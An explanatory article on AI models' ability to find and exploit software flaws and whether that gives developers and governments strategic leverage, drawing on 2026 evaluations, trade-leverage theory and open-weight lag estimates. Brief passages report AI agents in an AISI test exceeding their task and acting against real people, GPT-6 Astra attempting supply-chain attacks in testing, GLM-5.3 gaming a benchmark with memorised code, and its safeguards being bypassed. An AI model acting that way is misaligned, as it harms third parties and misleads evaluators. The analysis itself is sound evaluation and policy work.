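# AI Hacking Capability as Strategic Leverage for Governments and Companies

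## AI systems that find and exploit software flaws

AI hacking capability is the ability of an AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in software, for example to take over a computer or a whole network. For decades, programs have helped people look for such weaknesses. In 2026, general-purpose AI models, which also answer questions and draft documents, began to do most of the work themselves, cheaply enough to repeat it thousands of times. Two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, built the models with the strongest published results. Governments and businesses elsewhere now ask whether control of these models gives the companies, and the governments that can give them orders, power over everyone else.

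### From flaw to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. One such flaw remained for 27 years in OpenBSD, a free operating system with a reputation for security, before it was repaired. Computers that exchange data over the internet tell each other which pieces have arrived, and in 1998 OpenBSD's developers added a more efficient way of doing so. Their code checked only one end of the range of data that the other computer reported as received. This omission was harmless by itself, but combined with a second mistake in the same code, it let a stranger crash any OpenBSD machine that answered connections.

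A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about or has had no time to fix. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers found one in OpenBSD. They placed the software in a test environment isolated from the internet and asked the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, in effect, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a weakness might be and ran experiments to check. About a thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

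To do damage, an attacker also needs an exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability. In the OpenBSD case, the worst result was a crash. Mythos Preview found a more serious, 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system, and wrote an exploit without human help that gave someone with no account on a server complete control of it.

The last stage is the patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Anthropic has professionals check the most serious reports, sends them to the software's maintainers, and withholds the details until a patch exists or a deadline of at most 135 days passes. OpenBSD's maintainers have fixed the flaw in their system. A patch protects only those who install it, and anyone who studies it carefully can learn where the flaw was. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), Mythos Preview cut the time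 from a flaw's publication to a working exploit from weeks to hours. In one experiment, Anthropic gave it 21 patches for the core of Windows, and it built eight complete exploits that let an ordinary user take full control of the machine.

### Training, running and access

Mythos Preview was a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models when it appeared. Developers train such models by using large numbers of specialised chips to adjust their parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, over a vast body of text and other data. The developer pays for training before anyone can use the model. Running the finished model on a task costs far less, but the user pays each time. Developers measure this use in tokens, fragments of text a few characters long. The $20,000 spent on OpenBSD covered running Mythos Preview but not making it. Nobody could have bought the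 same result without Anthropic's permission.

That permission matters because Mythos Preview is a closed model, which users can reach only through the developer's service or a licensed cloud, and the developer can withdraw access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run the model and nobody can recall it. Kimi K3, which British and American government testers assessed in July 2026, is an open-weight model.

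Developers of closed models can also add safeguards that block or limit some uses. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's tests and risks, sorts hacking requests by how often they have an innocent purpose. Requests to write a computer worm almost never do, requests to develop an exploit sometimes do, and looking for vulnerabilities is everyday work for defenders. Anthropic monitored the vetted organisations that received Mythos Preview but did not block their requests. For models on general release, it planned to block worm writing and, in many or most cases, exploit development. In June 2026 it released one underlying model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 for selected users and Claude Fable 5, with fuller safeguards, for the public. A test with the safeguards off therefore measures what the developer and its chosen partners can do, which may be much more than an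 ordinary customer can.

### What the tests have measured

Much of the outside evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023. Its simpler tests are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025 no model could solve the expert-level puzzles. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview solved them in 73 percent of attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarises a later comparison in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, a gap probably too small to rank the two.

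An intruder in a company's network has to string dozens of steps together, while a puzzle tests one skill at a time. To test longer attacks, AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model receives an objective and works alone. The Last Ones imitates a company network. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from a first survey of the machines to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system. Zero Energy, the hardest range, appeared in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026. Its fictional company has much stronger protections, and its builders planted no route for an attacker to discover. The counts of complete successes below come from AISI, and those for Zero Energy also come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity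 simulation*.

| Model | Range | Complete successes | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 (2 of 10 in a first report) | May 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none | December 2026 |
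| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs | December 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | December 2026 |

Ten attempts is a small sample, and chance could account for part of the difference between three successes and six. But other results also suggest improvement. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, compared with 22 for the earlier Mythos Preview, and no model had finished Cooling Tower before May. A more serious limitation is that nobody defended these two networks or watched for intruders, and models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore declined to say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

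The institute also estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would take. In February 2026 it found that the length of hacking task the best models complete 80 percent of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin. The margin is hard to measure because only six of the institute's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

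AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, which was meant to be harder than its earlier ranges, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first try, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 worth of tokens. The median run cost $168, against $429 for GPT-6 Astra. These figures cover only running costs. The models worked out their own routes by experiment, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges.

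The test still covered less than a full attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the institute's caveats. The most important is that a badly configured router let the models reach protected internal services from the outset, so the test shows what they can do once inside, but not whether they could have got in. The range ran automated protection software but had no security team. Its designers had switched off one Windows defence that did not work in the simulation, and the models' safeguards were also off. According to Mynet's *GPT-6.2 Astra'dan 'ürküten' başarı*, OpenAI says that AISI tested a pre-release version and that the public one has tighter protections against risky requests.

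Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's advisory body on computer security, warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also noted the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The test cannot be used to rank the companies, because AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models.

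Tests on real products give a more mixed picture. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security laboratory that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Yet Irregular saw no success against a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In OpenAI's own assessment, however, Astra wrote an exploit within 12 hours that gave a user of a hardened operating system higher privileges. The two evaluations used different targets, so they need not conflict, but OpenAI, which reported the more impressive result, also sells the model.

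### Anthropic's claims and the doubts about them

The same caution applies to the claims that started the public debate. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, in every major operating system and every major web browser. Carlini and colleagues reported that Opus 4.6 had turned a set of flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Two weeks later, Mozilla announced that it had found and fixed 271 security vulnerabilities in Firefox with Mythos Preview.

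Critics objected that hardly anyone outside Anthropic could check the larger numbers, and the company conceded much of this. Over 99 percent of the flaws had no patch in April, so Anthropic kept the details secret. It published digital fingerprints of some reports, which will let readers confirm later that the documents existed at the time, but not how good they were. The figure of thousands of serious flaws is also partly extrapolated. Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of them. The security researcher Patrick Garrity has since described a much wider gap, with Mythos rating about 90 percent of its finds as highly severe and the software's maintainers rating closer to 60 percent that way.

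Mozilla's count is better evidence, because Mozilla knows its own code and had to fix the flaws the model found. But the count does not show that earlier models would have missed them. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners.

The other two doubts concern the Firefox exploits, and Anthropic's system card supports both. The model worked on the browser's JavaScript engine in an imitation of Firefox, without the sandbox that normally confines an attacker who has broken into one part of the browser. It started from crashes that Opus 4.6 had found, so the test measured skill at exploiting flaws, not finding them. The model succeeded in 181 of 250 trials (72.4 percent), almost always by using the same two bugs, which have since been patched.

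Anthropic reran the test without those two. *Section 3*, an unofficial online reading of the system card's charts, reports that Mythos Preview's headline number, its rate of full control, fell sharply to 4.4 percent of trials. The model still led, gaining at least partial control in 85.2 percent of trials, against 12.0 percent for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 7.6 percent for Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 overtook only Opus 4.6 on the combined score, although some critics have written that it overtook Mythos Preview in this second test.

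Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by an independent research group, reaches a similar view by a different method. Epoch combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, and estimates that Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. Epoch is less sure about its lead in finding vulnerabilities. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May, but spending on the search also jumped, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Epoch credits Mythos Preview with fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter, which reduces the human work of checking.

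### April to November 2026

On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and restricted it to chosen partners in Project Glasswing. That month it also turned down a Chinese think tank member's request for access. On 2 June it widened the programme to organisations in more than 15 countries, and on 9 June it released Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Three days later a United States government order barred foreigners from both models, and Anthropic cut off all customers until the government relented at the end of the month. On 23 July the British and American testers published their findings on the open-weight model Kimi K3 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In August Britain's AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its own tests had gone beyond the limits of their task and acted against real people. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, and on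 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluations. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, began offering free scans to open-source projects on 8 October, and released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public in mid-November. At the end of that month an attack that press reports described as AI-assisted disrupted online benefit services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. By 1 December the government had not said who was behind it.

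## What leverage is and what the argument assumes

Leverage is the ability to change what another actor does by giving, withholding or threatening something that actor cares about. Capability is what a system or its operator can do whether or not anyone else yields. A model that solves AISI's hardest cyber range demonstrates capability, and if every other model failed the same test, its developer would also have an advantage over its rivals. Neither the capability nor the advantage would show that a foreign government will drop a tax, or that a customer will accept a worse contract, to keep using the model.

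Influence is broader than leverage. A government that copies another country's safety rules because they look sensible has been influenced, even though nobody offered or threatened anything. Force differs from both because it changes what a target can do, as when an attacker shuts down a port's computers, whereas leverage would change what the port's managers choose to do.

These differences affect what counts as evidence. When a threat works, its maker does not have to carry it out, and both sides may prefer to keep quiet about it. A public cutoff proves only that the holder can exclude others, and separate evidence is needed to show that anyone changed course because of it or because they feared another.

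### Unequal dependence

Economists worked out the idea of leverage in trade long before anyone applied it to software. *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade and the New Geoeconomics*, a teaching note by Debaere (2025), describes geoeconomics as the study of how governments use economic strength to induce foreign actors to do what they otherwise would not. The field's founding book is Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). According to the economist Barry Eichengreen, it received one brief summary in a political science journal and hardly any citations from other economists.

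Hirschman argued that trade can make a state more powerful in two ways. Imports can strengthen it directly, as oil and metals strengthen an army, which he called the supply effect. Trade can also make partners dependent, so that the state gains power from being able to stop it. He called this the influence effect, and it fits the definition of leverage above.

If a small country sends half its exports to a large neighbour, and those goods make up one percent of the neighbour's imports, stopping the trade would cost the small country half its export earnings but only inconvenience the neighbour. The neighbour can therefore make demands. The sooner the small country could find other buyers, the less the neighbour can demand. A state can also create this dependence on purpose, by favouring partners that would struggle to trade elsewhere.

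A hacking model can have both of Hirschman's effects. A government that uses one to protect its own networks becomes stronger even if no other country wants the model, but it gains leverage only if someone else would be worse off without access to it. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, make a related distinction with military aircraft. A country can buy a modern air force abroad, but it still depends on a foreign supplier if it cannot design and build the aircraft itself. They propose measuring AI sovereignty as the share of a nation's AI computing power and models that it controls itself, so a country could be powerful and still score low on sovereignty.

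### Hubs that can exclude or watch

Hirschman's example involves two countries that trade with each other. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how a state can gain leverage over actors it hardly trades with. Economic networks tend to grow unevenly because new members join where most others already are. A messaging system that connects thousands of banks, for example, is more useful than one that connects ten. Traffic then passes through a few hubs, which businesses build for efficiency. Governments with authority over these hubs later find that they can also use them as leverage. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

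Farrell and Newman distinguish two such uses. A state can cut others off from the hub (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect). Their main case is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records and secretly used them to trace terrorist finance. In 2012, under American pressure, the European Union ordered SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

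The Iranian case looks like leverage as well as exclusion. Iran's foreign minister made lifting the ban a priority in the nuclear negotiations, and the eventual agreement included it. But Iran faced many other sanctions, so it is unclear how much this one contributed. More than three years also passed between the disconnection in March 2012 and the final negotiations in July 2015, and Iran had no comparable messaging service during that time. A country that expected an equally good AI model within a year would have a stronger reason to hold out.

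Authority over a hub was not enough by itself. The European Union and the United States both had power over SWIFT, but Farrell and Newman doubt that either could easily have acted alone in 2012. On the internet, American agencies could collect information from companies at home, but Washington lacked the legal means to make those companies cut other countries off and had commercial and political reasons to keep the network open. For AI models, export-control law gave Washington a legal tool, which it used in the June 2026 order.

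In *Sovereign by necessity?*, which has not been peer-reviewed, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue that frontier AI now fits the chokepoint pattern. They concede that the hub is a handful of products and the cloud services that deliver them, not a network. This difference weakens the analogy more than they acknowledge. A bank cannot usefully leave SWIFT unless many other banks leave too. A company that checks its code with Claude can switch to another model alone, and the new model will work just as well whether or not anyone else switches. The developer's hold therefore depends on how much better its model is than the alternatives. Farrell and Newman exclude markets with many suppliers, such as oil, from their theory because nobody controls a point through which everything must pass.

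### A simple model of yielding

A target that faces a threat has to compare the cost of yielding with the risk of refusing. Let L be its loss if the holder carries out the threat, S the part of that loss that a substitute recovers, and p the chance it assigns to the threat. It yields when

cost of yielding < p × (L − S).

Suppose, with invented figures throughout, that a country uses a foreign model to check the software that runs its power grid. Losing the model would cost the country $100 million in extra breaches and repairs. The producer state (where the model's developer is based) demands that the country drop a tax on foreign technology firms, which would cost the country $25 million.

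| Invented case | L ($m) | S ($m) | p | p × (L − S) ($m) | Response to a $25m demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute | 100 | 0 | 0.5 | 50 | Yields |
| Older open-weight model | 100 | 40 | 0.5 | 30 | Yields |
| Better open-weight model | 100 | 80 | 0.5 | 10 | Refuses |
| Better open-weight model, cutoff certain | 100 | 80 | 1 | 20 | Refuses |
| Older open-weight model, likely bluff | 100 | 40 | 0.1 | 6 | Refuses |

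When the substitute recovers 80 instead of 40, the largest demand the country would accept falls by two-thirds. The fourth row shows that L − S is a ceiling on that demand, since even a country certain of being cut off would not pay $25 million to avoid a loss of $20 million. With the better substitute, the country still loses something by refusing and would pay for access at an ordinary price.

Carrying out the threat also costs the holder something. Say the producer state values the tax concession at $30 million, and a cutoff would cost it $35 million in lost sales and other customers who leave. If the country refuses, the cutoff would cost the producer state $35 million without winning the concession. The producer state would do better to back down, unless it expects to gain more than $35 million from others believing its later threats. A target that can work this out will assign a low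 p, which is how the holder's cost affects the target's formula without being a separate term in it.

With the same figures, whether the threat is worth making depends on how likely the country is to yield. A producer state that always carries out its threats, and thinks the country has a 60 percent chance of yielding, expects to gain 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 35, or $4 million. At 50 percent, it expects to lose $2.5 million.

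The model assumes that yielding ends the danger. If the country with the older substitute expects a 30 percent chance of losing access even after it drops the tax, yielding lowers the risk only from 50 to 30 percent. That reduction is worth 0.2 × $60 million, or $12 million, so the country keeps the tax. A holder therefore has to convince others that it will keep access open if they yield, as well as that it will cut them off if they don't. When a government closes access without publishing criteria, as the United States did in June 2026, those excluded have little idea what would restore it.

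Real governments also worry about looking weak, which makes them less willing to yield, and they can rarely quantify L. The formula is useful mainly for identifying where people disagree. Someone who doubts that AI hacking capability gives leverage may think that the loss is small, the substitutes are good, the threats are empty, or the demands are too large.

### The five premises

The argument that control of this capability gives governments and companies leverage rests on five premises:

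1. Few actors hold the capability, and their lead lasts.
2. They can exclude others from it.
3. The excluded cannot replace what they lose.
4. Holders can credibly tie supply or harm to others' conduct.
5. Others then give way, at a price the holder is willing to pay.

Most of the public debate concerns the lead and the power to exclude, perhaps because test scores and government orders are easy to see. A lead and the power to exclude give the holder something others lack, but the excluded have no reason to concede anything unless the holder makes a demand and they believe that supply depends on meeting it.

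The premises also depend on one another. If the lead is short, a target can refuse now and bear the loss for the few months until it expects a substitute. If exclusion stops only honest customers, while others steal the model or reach it through intermediaries, the strongest rivals face no pressure. Each exclusion makes the next threat more believable, but "coercion invites exit", as Woodward and Rogoyski put it, because targets then have a reason to prepare.

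### Four routes

Holders could try to turn the capability into leverage by refusing access, granting it, keeping knowledge of flaws secret, or attacking. The formula applies to all four, but L and S stand for different things in each.

The worked example is a case of refusing access. The customer can use another developer's model, an older model or an open-weight one instead, and the holder loses sales and trust. Woodward and Rogoyski also raise a problem of credibility, because a promise of continued supply comes from a private firm with legal duties to its shareholders, creditors and home government. A foreign customer therefore has to trust several parties at once.

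A holder that offers access to the model makes a promise instead of a threat. L becomes what the target would gain from the model, and p becomes the chance that the holder delivers. The holder doesn't have to carry out a threat that works, but it does have to keep a promise that works, and supplying the model also strengthens the target. The holder also can't take back all of the benefit later. If a bank uses the model for six months and repairs the flaws it finds, the repairs remain when access ends, though the holder can still withhold help with new software and newly discovered kinds of attack.

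Secret knowledge of flaws is harder to bargain with. The holder might threaten to use a zero-day, or offer to disclose it in return for something. To be believed, it has to reveal that it knows something, and perhaps roughly where the flaw is, so the target's engineers learn where to look. The target may also learn of the flaw without a deal through rediscovery, the independent finding of a vulnerability that someone else already knows. S is then the chance that rediscovery happens in time, multiplied by the loss it would prevent.

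When the holder attacks or threatens to attack, L is the damage an attack would do and S is what backups, patches and manual controls would save. The holder also has to weigh the risk of retaliation. Keeping the model from others matters less here, because a target may have an equally good model and still run its hospitals on unpatched software. Writers on strategy call the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals together.

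A developer that monitors customers' requests, as Anthropic did with the organisations that received Mythos Preview, may learn which systems they are testing and what worries them. This could help it choose a threat or a price, but monitoring is not a separate route to leverage, because customers do not change their conduct in response to information that nobody mentions to them.

### Three thought experiments

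Suppose everyone has the same model and the computing power to run it. However capable the model is, refusing access would achieve nothing, because S equals L. Secret flaws would be less valuable, since every rival could search for them with the same model. Threats of attack would still be possible, but access to the model would not determine who could make them. A country with few connected systems could threaten one that runs everything online, while the reverse threat would have much less effect. Tests that measure only what a model can do would give the same results in this world as in one where a single company had the model.

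If one company has the model but the law makes it serve all customers on equal terms, its monopoly may make it very rich, but it cannot demand anything of a particular customer beyond the common price. SWIFT came close to this position. After it refused membership to the French postal service, the European Commission concluded in 1997 that SWIFT held a monopoly and had to admit such applicants. More institutions joined and came to depend on it. In 2012, European governments ordered SWIFT to shut out Iran. SWIFT's duty to serve everyone did not stop governments from ordering the cutoff, and it probably made the cutoff more harmful by increasing dependence on SWIFT.

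In the last case, one state has the model but keeps it secret, perhaps for fear that rivals would patch their systems or build models of their own. The state can steal documents and prepare attacks, which is a large advantage. But a target assigns no probability to a threat it has never heard, so p is zero and no demand can succeed, however great L is. The secret American use of SWIFT records was an advantage of this kind. Investigators could follow money because the people moving it did not know the records were being searched. To gain leverage, the state would have to disclose some of what it can do and accept that its targets will start fixing their systems.

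### Spread against exclusivity

A holder has to choose how widely to share the capability, and each choice weakens some form of leverage. Leverage through access requires customers who depend on the model. Wide access builds that dependence, but it also helps defenders fix the flaws that other forms of leverage rely on. For example, Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox flaws with Mythos Preview, and no government can now exploit them against an updated browser. A state therefore has reason to keep the model to itself if it wants to attack, and to sell it if it wants to bargain over supply.

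The spread of rival models can raise both L and S, so its effect on leverage is less obvious. When strong open-weight models reach more attackers, a defender that loses the best closed model is in greater danger, so L rises. The same models can also help the defender, which raises S. In the invented example, if L rises from 100 to 150 and S from 40 to 70, the gap widens from 60 to 80 and leverage grows. If S rises to 120 instead, the gap shrinks to 30. Woodward and Rogoyski expect well-resourced defenders to gain from AI while organisations with old systems and little money fall further behind. If so, an open-weight model could end a large bank's dependence on its supplier but do little for a small hospital that could not run it.

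Two precedents in their paper suggest how exclusivity erodes. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but the knowledge spread through academic publications and open-source software, and by 2000 the government had dismantled most of the controls. Exclusivity in satellite navigation took longer and cost more to erode. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built its own system and Russia revived one, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Open-weight models resemble encryption in that anyone can copy them, but running a large one still takes expensive hardware. Closed models are closer to GPS, where the substitutes came from governments that could pay for them and countries without the money kept relying on foreign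 satellites.

Farrell and Newman expect exit to become serious when allies attempt it, because US allies, especially in Western Europe, are the most likely to control important financial hubs or be able to build alternatives. AI may be different, since Woodward and Rogoyski judge that only a handful of states could train frontier models at the leaders' pace. For most allies, the quickest exit is therefore an open-weight model. Many of the prominent ones come from China, whose government could restrict future releases. Customers would still have their existing copies, but these would fall behind as closed models improved.

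## How long a lead in hacking capability lasts

An open-weight model is a good fallback only if it is nearly as capable as the closed model a customer has lost. The first premise of the argument for leverage is that few actors have the capability and that their lead lasts. Whether this is true therefore depends on how soon other developers match the leader and how soon anyone can download a comparable model.

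Anthropic's lead over other American developers lasted weeks. In April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI saw a comparable jump in hacking capability in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. NIST reports that by late July, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. A bank that Anthropic turned away could therefore try OpenAI. But both companies answer to the United States government, so for a foreign state, the lead that matters is the one American models as a group have over models available elsewhere.

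### Kimi K3 against American models

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured part of that gap by testing Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released as an online service on 16 July. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited them to some of their usual tests, and they called the results preliminary. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence.

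The main test was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerability and tries to achieve increasingly serious results, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of June, scored 24 percent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber exploits* gives an average of 76.2 percent for the American models. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result on any of the 41 tasks, whereas the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20.

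On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it a way in.

The gap is different for ordinary users because the testers switched off the American models' safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, so the scores compare the Chinese model as anyone can use it with American models as only their developers and chosen partners can. Someone whose request a closed model refuses may get more help from the weaker Chinese model. ExploitBench, the only benchmark behind the institutes' overall estimate for Kimi K3, also supplies the flaw, so it measures how well a model exploits flaws, not how well it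 finds them.

### The lag in months

To estimate how long a lead lasts, testers find the older closed model that a new open-weight model matches and count the months between their releases. In July, AISI did this for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai) and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, using 70 short hacking tasks and its cyber ranges. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

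CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, had hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's combined index of hacking tests to assess the newer GLM-5.3.

| Open-weight model | Compared on | Matches | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | AISI |
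| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch's index | Best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

The lag differs between kinds of work. On the cyber range The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier. AISI treats its cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them and cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

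AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 soon provided some evidence. When Zhipu announced the model in mid-August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On 29 September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) said that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". It also reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests.

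Anthropic's claim rests on close results on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). Anthropic sells closed models and has argued for restricting the strongest ones, so it gains from an alarming result, though it also gains from its own model looking unique. Irregular, the laboratory that assessed GPT-6 Astra, found that GLM-5.3 performed better than any other open-weight model it had tested but completed only three of its 13 attack scenarios. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in a separate test on open-source code with deliberately added flaws, the model drew on code it remembered from training in about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that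 remembers the original code can spot the change without understanding the flaw, so tests of this kind overstate its ability.

Other errors can make the measured gap between open and closed models too small or too large. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and suggests that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Its data cover general ability rather than hacking. Private testers also often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that may degrade them, which would exaggerate the gap.

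By the time GLM-5.3 came close to matching Mythos Preview, American developers had moved on to stronger models. In September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which later solved Zero Energy. If open-weight models again take four to seven months to catch up, one would match Astra between January and April 2027.

### Pointing a model at the flaw

Soon after the Mythos Preview announcement, the security company AISLE challenged the idea that only a frontier model could do such work. It showed eight other models the part of FreeBSD's code that contained the 17-year-old flaw, and all eight spotted it, including a small one that costs very little to run. AISLE, which sells its own system for finding flaws, concluded that the advantage lies less in the model than in the system around it, which chooses the code and checks the answers.

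AISLE's test showed models the relevant code, so it didn't measure whether they could find a flaw in a whole program. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operating system has 10,000 functions (self-contained pieces of code) and one has a serious flaw. A small model always recognises the flaw but also raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the sound functions. It would look perfect if shown only the flawed function, but on the whole system it would raise about 500 false alarms along with the one real find. If each report takes an engineer two hours to check, checking them all would take about 1,000 hours. A model with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent would raise about ten false alarms. Many flaws also depend on how distant parts of a program interact, and someone who knows the answer has already solved that part of the problem by choosing which code to show the model.

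AISLE's result still matters because attackers often have leads on where to look. In November the Israeli firm A Security gave several models the same 100 leads on web applications containing planted flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. DeepSeek's model cost $0.81 per confirmed find, against $31.85 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These costs exclude the work of finding the leads.

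A published patch can also give attackers a lead over users who have not yet received it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. For all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer. Each success cost about $1,000 and took at most 48 hours, although the whole project cost more than $100,000. The most recent attacks also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. A similar effort against Chrome failed.

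Closed models therefore have their widest lead in searching large systems without a hint, though even that lead may be narrowing. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers, working with GLM-5.3, found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit. Because people took part, it is unclear what the model would have found alone.

### Borrowed access and imitation

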